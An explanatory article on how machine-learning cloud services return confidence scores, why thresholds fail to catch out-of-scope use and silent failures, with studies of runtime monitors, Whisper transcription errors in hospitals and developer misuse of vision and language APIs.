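# Confidence thresholds and out-of-scope use of machine-learning cloud services

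## How a cloud service returns an answer with a score

A machine-learning cloud service is a trained model that one company runs on its own servers and that other people's software calls over the internet. The software sends an input and receives an answer, such as the objects in a photograph, the mood of a paragraph or the words in a recording. The provider is the company that trains, runs and updates the model, and the integrator is the developer or organisation that builds the service into an application. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and IBM have sold such services. In *Are Machine Learning Cloud APIs Used Correctly?*, Wan, Liu and colleagues counted more than 35,000 open-source projects that used Google's or Amazon's services in August 2020, over 14,000 of them less than a year old.

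Many of these services return a confidence score with each answer, a number meant to indicate how likely the answer is to be correct. The integrator's program usually compares this score with a fixed value, the threshold. If the score is at or above the threshold, the program acts on the answer, for example, by filing the photograph, blocking the message or opening the door. If the score is lower, the program takes a different action or none.

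### One request from start to finish

*Threshy* (Cummaudo, Barnett and colleagues, 2020) describes a tool for choosing thresholds and begins with the example of a photograph of a dog. An integrator's program sends a real image-recognition service a request containing little more than the photograph's web address and a setting, "maxResults", that caps the number of objects to report. The provider's servers run the model on the photograph and return a short block of structured text with a label, "dog"; a score, 0.792; and a bounding box, the coordinates of a rectangle around the animal.

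The integrator's program, rather than the service, then determines whether to accept the answer. This check can be a single line of code. The program would accept "dog" with a threshold of 0.7 but reject the same answer with a threshold of 0.8.

Google's current image service works in much the same way. Google Cloud's *Detect multiple objects* gives the example of a photograph in which the service finds six things: a bicycle wheel (0.896), a bicycle (0.887), a second wheel (0.635), a picture frame (0.621), a tire (0.559) and a door (0.516). A program with a threshold of 0.6 would keep the first four and drop the tire and the door. The reply also carries the standard web status code "200 OK", which means that the server processed the picture and sent a result, whether or not it identified the objects correctly.

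Some providers give the integrator more controls. Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), runs an image service called Rekognition. According to AWS's *DetectLabels*, an integrator can cap the number of labels, include or exclude specific labels or categories, and set a minimum confidence. Setting a minimum moves the threshold to the provider's side, because Rekognition leaves out every label that scores below it. If the integrator doesn't set one, AWS applies a default. Either way, the program can't distinguish a label that just missed the minimum from one that the model never produced. The reply includes the model's version number, so an integrator who records it can at least notice a new version.

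Integrators cannot see which algorithm the provider selected or which hyper-parameters (the settings that a model's makers fix for training) it used, and they cannot adjust the trained model. Cummaudo and colleagues add that providers leave most of their assumptions undocumented, including those about the training data and the processing steps. So nobody outside the provider can work out from the documentation how well the service will do on a particular application's pictures. The integrator has to measure it by collecting examples from the application, having people label them correctly to make a benchmark dataset, and running them through the service.

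The measurement also has to be repeated for each model. The same researchers plot the scores that two spam filters gave to 100 emails. The harmless emails cluster around 0.12 with one filter and around 0.65 with the other. A cut-off at 0.5 would put the two clusters on opposite sides, although both contain harmless emails.

### Counting right and wrong answers

Suppose a pet-adoption website puts an uploaded photograph on its "dogs" page whenever the service returns the label "dog" with a score of at least 0.7. To find out how well this works, the site's staff look at 100 uploaded photographs and compare what they see with what the program did. These numbers are invented.

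| | Program accepts "dog" (score 0.7 or above) | Program does not accept "dog" (lower score, or no such label) |
|---|---|---|
| **Photograph shows a dog** | 34 true positives | 6 false negatives |
| **Photograph shows no dog** | 5 false positives | 55 true negatives |

"Positive" and "negative" refer to what the program did, and "true" and "false" to whether that was right. A true positive is a dog that the program put on the dogs page. A false positive is a cat or a sofa that it put there too. A false negative is a dog that it left out, and a true negative is a non-dog that it left out. The program treated 89 of the 100 photographs correctly, but visitors to the dogs page see 39 photographs, 5 of which are wrong.

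These counts depend on both the service and the threshold. If the site raises its threshold to 0.8, the dog that scored 0.792 moves from the true positives to the false negatives, even though the model's output is the same. Some of the five false positives may also become true negatives. Raising a threshold can only move photographs from the left column to the right, so it can reduce false positives but may add false negatives. Whether to raise it depends on how harmful each kind of error is.

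Four counts are easy to read when there is only one label. A service that can attach many labels to one input needs four counts for every pairing of label and class, and the table soon becomes too large to read. Cummaudo and colleagues therefore reduce the table to three totals in their tool: true positives, false positives and "missed positives", their name for false negatives.

### The forms a score takes

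The dog's 0.792 is only one kind of score. Services on the market in 2026 return several kinds of quantity, and some return none.

The score for an image label is most commonly a plain number. Google's object detector uses a decimal between 0 and 1. Google Cloud's *Class LocalizedObjectAnnotation (3.4.5)*, the reference entry for this part of the reply, describes it only as "Score of the result" and gives the range. Amazon's Rekognition uses a scale from 0 to 100. In AWS's example, a seaside picture yields "lighthouse" at 98.4629, "rock" at 79.2097 and "sea" at 75.061. An integrator who moves from Google to Amazon and leaves a threshold of 0.8 in the code will accept almost every label. A single object can also produce several labels. For a tulip in another AWS example, Rekognition returns "flower", "plant" and "tulip", all at 99.0562, so a program cannot use the score to choose between the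 general word and the specific one.

A field named "score" does not always hold a confidence. Google's service for judging the emotion of a text, as Wan and colleagues describe it, returns a score from −1 to 1 and a magnitude from 0 upwards. The score gives the direction of the emotion, negative or positive, and the magnitude gives its strength. A score of −0.9 therefore means that the text is strongly on the negative side, not that the model is unsure.

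Other services replace the number with words. Google's SafeSearch feature checks a picture for five kinds of content: adult, spoof, medical, violent and racy. For each, it returns one of five likelihood bands, from "VERY_UNLIKELY" through "POSSIBLE" to "VERY_LIKELY". In the sample reply from Google Cloud's *Detect explicit content (SafeSearch)*, one picture gets "LIKELY" for violence, "POSSIBLE" for racy content and "UNLIKELY" for adult content. An integrator can still set a threshold, but only at the border between two bands. Google Cloud gives the example of an application that sends pictures rated "POSSIBLE" or higher to a human reviewer.

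Rekognition's CompareFaces operation searches one picture for a face from another. For each match, AWS returns two numbers that are easy to confuse. The similarity score indicates how closely the two faces match, and the confidence value indicates how likely it is that the rectangle marked in the picture contains a face. A clear photograph of a stranger could get a very high confidence and a low similarity. The integrator sets the threshold on similarity with the "similarityThreshold" parameter. This choice can have physical consequences, as in Automatic-Door, an open-source project Wan and colleagues found that opens or closes a door based on the operation's result.

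Language models, which write text in reply to text or pictures, have a different kind of score. Such a model produces its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Some providers will return the logarithm of the probability of the token that the model produced, the log-probability or "logprob", and often those of the leading alternatives. If the log-probability is ℓ, the probability is e^ℓ. A value of 0 means a probability of 1, and the more negative the value, the less probable the token was. A developer's printout in the forum thread *Get logprobs at output token level* shows about −0.00019 for the first token of a greeting, and e^(−0.00019) is roughly 0.9998. For an answer of several tokens, the program adds up the log-probabilities, which amounts to multiplying the probabilities:

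log P(answer) = ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ

The result is the probability that the model would write exactly this string of tokens after this input. A different wording of the same answer has its own probability. If a model could reply either "dog" or "a dog", the two replies split the probability that a labelling service would report under one label.

OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, a 2026 model, can return log-probabilities only when its "reasoning effort" is set to "none". Reasoning effort controls how many tokens of intermediate working the model generates before it answers. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* says that developers must remove the log-probability fields from their requests at any other effort setting. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, which OpenAI recommends for more demanding work, have no "none" setting, so an integrator who chooses either of them cannot get log-probabilities. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2*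 has the same rule for an earlier model and adds that a request for log-probabilities at any setting other than "none" raises an error.

Other services return no score. Anthropic offers a compatibility layer that lets software written for OpenAI's interface call its Claude models. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, the layer ignores requests for log-probabilities, and the corresponding field in the reply is always empty. The program receives an answer and no error message, but it has no score to compare with a threshold.

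Google has moved in the same direction. In July 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced log-probabilities for the company's Gemini models and recommended them for building more reliable applications. A developer, J_Kvt, reported on Google's forum, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, that Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned log-probabilities but the two newer models did not. The reply was that this was "WAI" (working as intended) for all 3.X models.

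Developers who use older labelling services may face this change without choosing it. Microsoft will retire its Azure Image Analysis service on 25 September 2028, and the replacements it lists include generative models. An application that accepts a label if its score is at least 0.8 may then need a different source for that score.

### The argument for acting on a high score

When a service returns a score, the usual reasoning is that the application can safely act on any answer that scores at or above a well-chosen threshold. "Safely" means that wrong actions are no more frequent or harmful than the integrator has decided to accept. The five misfiled photographs on the dogs page, for example, may be tolerable. The argument has six premises.

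1. **A correct answer is one the application can use.** When the service's label is right, it also settles the question that the integrator needs answered. For the adoption site, a photograph that truly shows a dog is a photograph that belongs on the dogs page.

2. **The score tracks correctness on the integrator's data.** Answers with higher scores are right more often, and this holds for the pictures that the site's own users upload as well as for the provider's test pictures. A stricter form of the premise is calibration, under which answers scored 0.9 are right about 90% of the time.

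3. **The threshold fits the costs, and the integrator chose it on representative data.** The value reflects what a false positive and a false negative each cost this application. The benchmark dataset behind the choice resembles the inputs that the application will receive in use.

4. **Out-of-scope inputs score low.** Sooner or later someone will send the service something that the provider never built, tested or documented it for; on the adoption site it might be a child's drawing or a scanned vaccination record. The premise is that the answers to such inputs fall below the threshold, so that one comparison stops them along with the ordinary doubtful cases.

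5. **The application handles unaccepted cases well.** Every threshold above the lowest possible score can leave some answers unaccepted. The application does something sensible with them, for instance by escalation, which means passing the case to a person or to a stronger model, and whoever receives the case has the time and the information to deal with it.

6. **None of this changes over time.** The provider's model, the inputs that users send, the costs of errors and the people who review the doubtful cases all stay close enough to what they were when the integrator chose the threshold.

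## What counts as out-of-scope use

Testing the premise that out-of-scope inputs receive low confidence scores requires a definition of "scope". Providers, researchers and engineers use the word in at least four senses, and an input can be in scope under some of them but not others.

| Meaning | What it contains | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| **Declared scope** | Uses that the provider's documents describe as intended or tested | Anyone who reads the documents |
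| **Training distribution** | Inputs like those the provider trained the model on | Mainly the provider, since integrators rarely see the data |
| **Model scope** | Inputs that the model answers correctly | Anyone with correctly labelled examples, but only for those examples |
| **Operating conditions** | Inputs and circumstances that the application will meet in use | Mainly the integrator |

OpenAI's speech-recognition model, Whisper, was trained on many languages that it may not transcribe reliably. The model card for OpenAI's *whisper tiny* reports 680,000 hours of training audio in English and 98 other languages, but strong results in only about ten languages. If an integrator builds a telephone service for speakers of one of the remaining languages, the calls will be in a language that Whisper was trained on and that the service is designed to handle, but many of the transcripts may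 be wrong.

A use of a service can be out of scope because of its purpose or its inputs, even if the answers are right. A service can also give wrong answers when the use is well within scope.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

A monitor is separate software that accepts or rejects the model's answer to each input. Researchers have often graded monitors on how well they detect out-of-distribution inputs, those unlike the training data, assuming that these are the inputs the model gets wrong. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that monitors should instead be graded on the model errors they catch.

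They define the scope of a model f as the set of inputs on which its answer f(x) matches the correct answer Ω(x):

scope of f = { x : f(x) = Ω(x) }

Everything else is out-of-model-scope. This set is specific to one model, so it changes when a provider replaces the model, even if the training data and documentation stay the same.

The boundary of the training distribution is much harder to draw. Guérin and colleagues brightened pictures from CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and tested an image classifier on them. The classifier was right on 93.7% of the original pictures, 80.4% at a brightness factor of 2, 55.2% at 3 and 37.9% at 4. No brightness factor clearly marks where the pictures become out-of-distribution. A monitor that rejected everything at factor 2 would discard about four correct answers for every error it stopped.

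The main experiment used three collections of familiar pictures: CIFAR10; CIFAR100, which has a hundred classes; and SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. It paired each collection with nine unfamiliar sets: three of subjects the model had no label for, three of brightened, blurred or pixelated pictures, and three of pictures altered to fool the model. With two neural networks, this gave 54 test scenarios.

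Guérin and colleagues then simulated a perfect out-of-distribution detector. They knew which set each picture came from, so they could reject every unfamiliar picture and accept every familiar one. Even on the novel subjects, where every answer is wrong by definition, the detector caught a median of less than 93% of errors. It missed the errors on familiar pictures because it accepted all of those pictures. The detector did worse on the degraded and deliberately altered pictures, where it also rejected many correct answers.

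The 93% is probably too high, because it depends on how many novel pictures the test contains. The CIFAR10 classifier is wrong on 6.3% of familiar pictures. If half of all inputs are novel, a perfect novelty detector catches about 94% of the errors. If only 1 input in 100 is novel, then 10,000 inputs contain 100 errors on novel pictures and about 624 on familiar ones, so the detector catches only 14% of the errors.

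Real monitors also ranked differently under the two ways of grading. Of the six that Guérin and colleagues compared, Outside-the-Box was clearly the best at catching errors, but not at spotting unfamiliar pictures.

A network can be wrong even about inputs it was trained on. One of the networks misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training pictures. When the researchers left misclassified pictures out of the examples used to define "safe" inputs for Outside-the-Box, the share of errors it caught rose from 75% to 77%, and the share of its rejections that were justified barely changed.

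One can tell whether a live input is inside a model's scope only by already knowing the correct answer for that input. I find no way around this limitation, and Guérin and colleagues do not claim to offer one.

The definition therefore works as a standard for grading monitors on labelled examples, but integrators cannot apply it to prevent out-of-scope use in a running application.

### One scheme for a landing aircraft

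Three of the same researchers later worked on software that finds the runway in pictures from a landing aircraft. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) combines operating conditions, training distribution and model scope in one scheme. It starts from the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions under which the designers intend a system to work. The ODD for the runway software requires clear daylight, a fully visible runway with standard markings, and an aircraft within 3 nautical miles and a set range of angles. An ODD is a written plan, so an aircraft can meet conditions that differ from it.

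In the scheme, the training distribution lies inside the operational design domain (ODD), and the model scope partly overlaps the training distribution. An input can cause problems if it falls outside the ODD, if it falls inside the ODD but differs from the training data, or if it resembles the training data but the model still gets it wrong.

Only 7,868 of the 12,212 training images, about 64%, met the position and angle limits, and the researchers removed the rest. The integrator of a cloud service can't filter the training data this way, because the provider holds it.

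Dario and colleagues built one monitor for each type of problem and tested them on 2,212 new images. All figures below are percentages of those images.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 |
| ODD | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 |
| Out-of-distribution | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 |
| Out-of-model-scope | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 |

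The researchers conclude that the monitors complement one another, but the table can also be read as showing that two of them were little better than random rejection at catching errors. The ODD monitor rejected 20.5% of the images, and the model was wrong on 22% of those, barely above its overall error rate of 20.2%. The out-of-distribution monitor did no better, but the model was wrong on 38% of the images that the out-of-model-scope monitor rejected.

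The monitors' ranking reversed when the researchers damaged the images. With light random noise, the model was wrong on 31.9% of them. The out-of-distribution monitor caught all of these errors, but it rejected 99.8% of the images, including nearly all of the 68% the model had handled correctly. The out-of-model-scope monitor caught only about an eighth of the errors. Whether rejecting nearly everything is acceptable depends on how often such noise occurs and what the pilots can do without the system.

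*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026) has since used "out-of-model-scope" in a second sense, for images where the model's internal representation lacks the features it needs, such as runway edges. Under this definition, an image can be in scope even if the model puts the runway in the wrong place.

### The onion shell model

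A different approach starts from the reasons an answer may be wrong. Kläs and Vollmer proposed the "onion shell" model in 2018, and Kläs (2018), in *Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI and Machine Learning*, describes its three layers:

- **Model fit** is the uncertainty that remains because the model itself is imperfect, even with good inputs of the intended kind.
- **Input quality** adds the uncertainty that comes from poor inputs, such as dark or blurred pictures.
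- **Scope compliance** concerns the chance that someone is using the model outside its intended application.

Kläs gives the example of a model for all valid traffic signs in Germany as seen from passenger cars in 2016. This scope specifies a place, a period and a point of view. A road in the United States is outside it, and strictly speaking, a German road in 2017 is too. Germany introduced, changed or withdrew more than 40 signs that year.

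The designers decide where one layer ends and the next begins. Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs (2022), in *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates*, treat rain as a matter of input quality because their application should work in many kinds of weather. Dario and colleagues put rain outside the ODD. Designers who include rain have to test in it, but if they exclude it, they may not know how often the model fails in rain.

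*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a stop-sign detector intended for public streets in Germany. The detector may miss a sign without warning at most 0.2% of the time. If the car never leaves this scope, fewer than 149 misses on 100,000 test pictures are enough to show, at a confidence level of 99.99%, that the detector meets this limit.

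But the car might cross into France, or Germany might redesign the sign. Let e be the failure rate within scope and q the probability that a use is out of scope. Nobody can collect a representative sample of everything outside the scope, so Kläs and colleagues assume that every out-of-scope use fails:

P(failure) ≤ e(1 − q) + q

If the out-of-scope rate q is 0.0005, the in-scope failure rate e can be at most (0.002 − 0.0005) / (1 − 0.0005), or about 0.0015. One out-of-scope use in 2,000 therefore takes up a quarter of the permitted failures. If q exceeds 0.002, the detector misses the target even if it never fails in Germany.

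This assumption is deliberately harsh, because an integrator can't count on successes that nobody has measured. The detector would probably recognise a French stop sign, which is also a red octagon with the word "STOP", and the brightened photographs show that models often cope with unfamiliar inputs. An integrator can bring France into the tested scope by collecting and labelling French pictures.

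### How providers declare scope

A model card is a document describing a model's intended uses, training data, test results and known limits. Amazon's "service cards" and Microsoft's "transparency notes" serve a similar purpose.

Whisper's model card describes scope in terms of both users and uses. It names AI researchers as the main intended users but adds that developers may also find the model useful, especially for English. It recommends against use in "high-risk domains like decision-making contexts" and says it is inappropriate to use Whisper to infer human attributes. It also warns that the model may produce text that nobody spoke and strongly recommends that users test it in their own setting before deploying it.

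That last piece of advice matters because the card leaves many questions unanswered. It gives no rate for invented text. It does not mention medicine, so a clinic has to work out whether a consultation note belongs to a "decision-making context". It describes the training audio only as collected from the internet. It reports word error rates for the smallest version of Whisper, but these are 7.54% on one set of recordings, 17.15% on another and 141% on a third. (The rate can exceed 100% because it counts added words.) An integrator can't tell from these figures what the error rate would be in a new application.

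### Ordinary speech in a hospital

Hospitals have used Whisper in the kind of setting that the card seems to warn about. In October 2024, Burke and Schellmann of the Associated Press reported in *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things* that more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using a Whisper-based tool from Nabla, which transcribes and summarises conversations between patients and doctors. Nabla estimated that the tool had transcribed 7 million visits.

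The conversations are ordinary speech, and Whisper transcribes most ordinary English speech well. Nabla designed for these conditions and had trained the model further on medical language. The use is out of scope because of its purpose, which OpenAI advises against. The model cannot detect that purpose from the recording. The same conversation could come from a television drama, and the model would return the same words with the same scores. The premise that out-of-scope cases score low therefore fails here, and no confidence threshold can catch this kind of use, however good the score is.

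The purpose matters because it affects how much harm an error can do. For *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke, Choi and colleagues ran 13,140 short segments of recorded interviews through OpenAI's Whisper service in 2023. Some of the speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. The researchers looked for text that changed between two runs and went beyond what the speaker had said, then checked it by hand. They confirmed inventions in 187 segments, or 1.4%. In one, Whisper added "Thank you for watching!" after an unfinished sentence about Cinderella. The researchers judged 38% of the inventions harmful. Some described violence, and others made up relationships or health conditions.

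An invented illness in a patient's record could affect treatment, so it is more serious than an invented thank-you in a home video's subtitles. The 1.4% figure is not an estimate for hospitals, because the sample contained an unusually large share of people with aphasia and the researchers tested OpenAI's general service rather than Nabla's version. Their method could also miss an invention that the service produced the same way twice.

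Silence is a bigger problem than one would expect from the low rate. Koenecke and colleagues found more invented text in transcripts for people whose recordings contained longer stretches without speech. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) tested recordings with no speech, for which the correct transcript is empty. Whisper large-v3 produced text for 40.3% of them, according to the summary in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026). On another set of non-speech recordings, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, measured a rate of 86.88%, which they reduced to 27.33% by adjusting the model's internal activity. The rate evidently depends heavily on the sounds. Consultations also contain pauses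 and background noise, so an integrator can't assume the application will never receive such audio.

Nabla told the Associated Press that clinicians had to edit and approve each note. Healthcare IT News' *OpenAI's general purpose speech recognition model is flawed, researchers say* reports that Nabla also uses those edits and users' comments to detect wrong content. But edits reveal only the errors a clinician notices, and Nabla's tool erased the original audio, so nobody could check a doubtful sentence against the recording later.

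### Attacks and forbidden uses

Out-of-scope use usually has no malicious intent. In an adversarial attack, however, someone deliberately alters an input, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the model gives a wrong answer with high confidence. Guérin and colleagues use this intent to distinguish attacks from ordinary changes in the input. The distinction matters because an attacker can keep searching until a wrong answer passes the threshold. An integrator's measured error rate on accidental blur or noise is therefore a poor guide to how the application would perform under attack.

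A provider's terms of use determine what a customer may do with a service, which is separate from what the model does well. Whisper's model card cautions against transcribing people who have not consented to the recording, an objection that applies however accurate the transcript is. A customer can also follow every term and still use a service on a language or type of recording that nobody has tested.

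The card's advice on high-risk domains is a recommendation, and OpenAI acknowledges there that it cannot restrict a released model to its intended uses. A cloud provider has more control because it can cut off a customer. But it receives only the recording, and may never learn whether the transcript is used in a video's subtitles or a patient's file.

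## Silent failure: wrong results without an error message

In a silent failure, an application does the wrong thing without giving an exception, error code or warning. For example, when Whisper added a sentence that nobody had spoken, the program that requested the transcript received it in the usual form.

Crashes, timeouts and rejected requests are easier to notice than silent failures. A crash stops the program, a timeout leaves it waiting for a reply that doesn't come, and a rejected request returns an error code that the program can record or respond to. Amazon's image services, for example, accepted only pictures under 5 MB, and Google's only those under 10 MB. Wan and colleagues found that 206 of the 360 open-source applications they studied (57%) neither checked their inputs nor handled the resulting exceptions. The Automatic-Door project could have stopped working if someone had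 installed it with a high-resolution camera. That would be a serious fault, but people at the door would notice it straight away, and shrinking the pictures would fix it.

Silent failures also occur outside machine learning. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentProbe*, sent deliberately malformed requests to commercial data services from 27 vendors. One people-search service returned 28,417 results for the seniority "vp" at companies of a certain size but none for "vice_president". When the researchers wrote the company size with a hyphen instead of a comma, the service ignored that condition and returned 160,884 people. All of these replies had the success code 200.

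The outcome depended largely on how the provider had written down its rules. All 111 requests that broke a rule written in a form software could check produced an error, but 44 of the 61 that broke a rule found only in the explanatory text failed silently. A service can automatically reject an input only for breaking a checkable rule, such as "under 5 MB" but not "shows a pet".

### Why the service always has an answer

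A classifier with a fixed list of labels has no way to reject a picture because of what it shows. Suppose a pet classifier has only the labels "dog", "cat" and "rabbit", and someone uploads a scanned vaccination record. The model computes a raw number z for each label. A standard last step, the softmax function, turns these numbers into scores that add up to 1:

score of label i = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + e^(z₃))

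If the raw numbers are 2.0 for "dog", 0.5 for "cat" and 0.1 for "rabbit" (invented figures), the scores are about 0.73, 0.16 and 0.11. The service returns "dog" with its score, and a program with a threshold of 0.7 accepts it. Any raw numbers produce scores that add up to 1, so the model always has a best label to return. The reply has the same success code as for a real dog.

*Automatic and Efficient Customization of Neural Networks for ML Applications* (Liu, Wan and colleagues, 2023) describes services that can attach several labels to one picture. The model gives each label its own score between 0 and 1, and the service returns either the labels above a cut-off set by the service or a fixed number of the highest-scoring ones. With a cut-off, the reply can be an empty list, which still counts as a successful reply. The program can't tell whether the picture contained nothing of interest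 or the model failed to recognise what was there.

### Correct labels that the program ignores

A service can also give the right answer and still cause a silent failure. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2023) measured how often this happens in *Run-Time Prevention of Software Integration Failures of Machine Learning APIs*. They ran 100 tests on each of 55 open-source Python applications whose next step depends on the output of Google's vision, language or speech services. They searched the web for pictures and texts that should trigger each path through the program's code. For the speech services, ten volunteers recorded sentences. At least two of the researchers checked what the application should do in each test.

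Of the 5,500 tests, 860 (15.6%) failed. Only 4 of these failures were crashes, and the other 856 were silent. In 566 of the failures, the service's answer was correct but didn't fit the program. Wrong answers from the service caused the other 294.

One of the applications, Flood-Depths, estimates the depth of floodwater from vehicles in street pictures. In simplified form, its code does this:

```
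expected = ["Car", "Van", "Truck", "Boat", "Toy vehicle"]

for item in reply:
    if item.label in expected:
        estimate_flood_depth(item)
```

In one test video, the service correctly labelled a car "Vehicle". That word isn't on the program's list, and the program had no instruction for unexpected labels, so it skipped the car without raising an error. If the program skips enough vehicles, it underestimates the flood or gives no estimate at all.

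A confidence threshold can't prevent this failure. Suppose the service gave "Vehicle" a score of 0.95. With a threshold of 0.9, the label passes but doesn't match anything on the list. With a threshold of 0.99, the program discards the label before comparing it with the list. The program ignores the car in both cases, as it would with no threshold. The argument's first premise, that the application can use any correct answer, is false here, so a higher score would make no difference.

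About a third of all failures involved labels that were more general or more specific than the program expected, or that were synonyms of the expected label. RoomR, a property-management application, files a photograph under "Electrical" if the first label is "Light" or one of a few related terms. For a ceiling light, the service returned "Roof lantern", which was correct but not on the list.

In about a quarter of the failures, the service described something else in the picture. A photo-album application was meant to detect buildings, but the top labels for a castle in the countryside were sky, tree and grass. Raising the threshold can only make this worse, since the castle is the less prominent object. Lowering it might help if the model gave the castle a score. Another 3% or so of the failures involved the wrong kind of description, such as "Plastic" for a wall socket.

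Wan and colleagues also tested whether confidence scores could reveal these failures. They ran 6,500 new tests on 65 applications, and 1,026 failed. They tried every whole-number alarm threshold from 60% to 100% and chose the one that worked best on those same tests, 72%. Even with this advantage, the alarm caught only 154 failures, or 15%, and went off 162 times when nothing was wrong. The median score was 80% for outputs that suited the program and 79% for those that didn't. "Roof lantern" scored 75%, above the threshold, so it didn't trigger the alarm.

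The scores were somewhat informative. About half of the runs that triggered the alarm had failed, compared with 16% of all runs. But an integrator who relied on the alarm would have missed 85% of the failures. Even a perfectly accurate service would have raised the share of correct runs only from 84% to 89%.

The researchers chose inputs to cover the paths through each program roughly evenly, so the 15.6% failure rate is not an estimate for everyday use. In 99% of the failures, the picture, text or recording should have triggered one of the program's specific actions. An application that mostly receives irrelevant pictures would fail less often. Its users might also take longer to notice a failure, because the program usually does nothing even when it works correctly.

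The integrator of Flood-Depths could fix this case by adding "Vehicle" to the list. Thirteen of the 55 applications passed every test, and some of them had a table covering every label the service might return. Such a table is harder to build for Google's image service, which has about 20,000 labels, and a new version of the model may tend to return different ones.

### How often developers misuse these services

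Wan and colleagues found misuses in 69% of the 360 applications they studied, but their count includes practices that only waste time or money, such as sending unnecessarily large pictures. At most 39 of the applications, or 11%, called the wrong service for the task or misread its output, which are the misuses most likely to cause silent failures.

Whats-In-Your-Fridge suggests recipes from a photograph of the user's fridge. It called a service that describes the picture as a whole instead of one that lists the objects in it, so it was bound to miss most of the food. Phoenix, a fire-warning application, had the same flaw and could miss a small flame.

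Misreading the output was more common. According to the documentation for Google's emotion service, a text is neutral if either its score or its magnitude is close to zero. Of the 62 applications that used the service, 24 (39%) didn't follow this rule. JournalBot treated every score below zero as a sign of unhappiness, so a diary entry with a score of −0.02 would bring up a message suggesting that the writer was having a hard time. The program had access to both the score and the magnitude, and no confidence threshold would have corrected this mistake.

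Ben Amor, Abdellatif and Ghaleb extended the list to 20 misuses in *A Comprehensive Multi-Vocal Empirical Study of ML Cloud Service Misuses* (2025). They drew on earlier research, providers' documentation and 87 open-source projects, then surveyed 50 practitioners. Many of the misuses concern the cost and speed of training models, but five involve inputs, outputs and monitoring.

*MLmisFinder* (Ben Amor, Selvanayagam and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector that looks for seven of the 20 misuses by reading a program's source code without running it. The researchers ran it on 817 repositories (online code collections). In 107 repositories that they also checked by hand, 96.7% of the detector's reports were correct on average, and it found 97% of the misuses.

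| Misuse | Possible result | Practitioners who had met it | Repositories flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinterpreting output | The program acts on only part of the answer | 82% | 1.5% |
| Calling the wrong service | The answers don't suit the task | 74% | Not tested |
| Ignoring mismatched data formats | The model receives missing or unexpected fields | 82% | 97% |
| Ignoring changes in the inputs (data drift) | Accuracy falls without anyone noticing | 84% | 98% |
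| Mishandling limits on requests | The provider delays or rejects requests | 76% | 36% |

The practitioner figures include only respondents who agreed that the practice was a misuse, and they count anyone who had encountered it in at least some projects.

The 98% figure for data drift may overstate how many teams fail to monitor their inputs. The detector flags a repository if it finds no monitoring library or no use of one in the code. As Ben Amor and colleagues point out, a team may monitor its inputs with a separate service that the detector can't detect. The detector's high accuracy on the 107 repositories doesn't rule this out, because it was measured against the judgments of people who read the code, and they couldn't see an outside service either.

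The 1.5% figure for misread outputs needs a different correction because it is a share of all repositories, many of which may not use a service whose output is easy to misread, whereas the earlier 39% is a share of the applications that used Google's emotion service. The detector also found only 76% of the misread outputs in the hand-checked sample. The 2021 study's own automatic checker flagged 37% of a larger set of applications that used the emotion service, but when Ben Amor and colleagues ran that checker on 68 repositories, only 17% of its reports were right. The hand-checked 39% is therefore more reliable than the 37%.

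Applications that use language models have similar problems. Shao, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Correctly Integrated into Software Systems?*, examined 100 open-source applications that combine a language model with a searchable store of documents. They found that 83% didn't check the format of the model's input and 26% received output in a format that didn't suit the rest of the program. An integrator can tell a language model which labels to use, which Flood-Depths couldn't do with its labelling service, but the program still has to check that the reply follows the instruction.

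### Repairing the output

Wan and colleagues built a tool, SmartGear, that sits between the service and the application and tries to repair unsuitable outputs while the program runs. It first analyses the code to find the labels that trigger an action. For Flood-Depths, these are the five words on the list. If a reply contains at least one of them, SmartGear normally lets it through.

Otherwise, SmartGear looks up the labels in Wikidata, a public database that records relationships such as "a van is a kind of vehicle". It can then add one of the expected words to the reply, so that the program acts on the car it would have skipped. Some labels could lead to more than one action. "Furniture", for example, could refer to something in RoomR's electrical list or its plumbing list. In that case, SmartGear cuts the picture into four and sends the pieces back to the service, which may return more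 specific labels. It uses the same method to look for objects that the service may have missed because of a larger one.

SmartGear looks for wrong answers by comparing the output with recent results for similar inputs or with results from related services. It also looks for near matches in text, so if a voice assistant expects "play the song" and the transcript reads "play song", SmartGear supplies the expected phrase.

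In the 6,500 tests, SmartGear cut failures from 1,026 to 349 and raised the share of correct runs from 84.2% to 94.6%. It gave 26 false alarms, and 9 of its repairs made a correct output wrong. It added 6% to the running time on average.

Most of the failures SmartGear missed involved an overlooked object, and over a third involved wrong answers. SmartGear also has trouble with a wrong answer that is on the program's list. If the service labels a cat "dog", the adoption site's program finds a match on its list and puts the cat on the dogs page. The tool is therefore much better suited to finding missed actions than to preventing mistaken ones.

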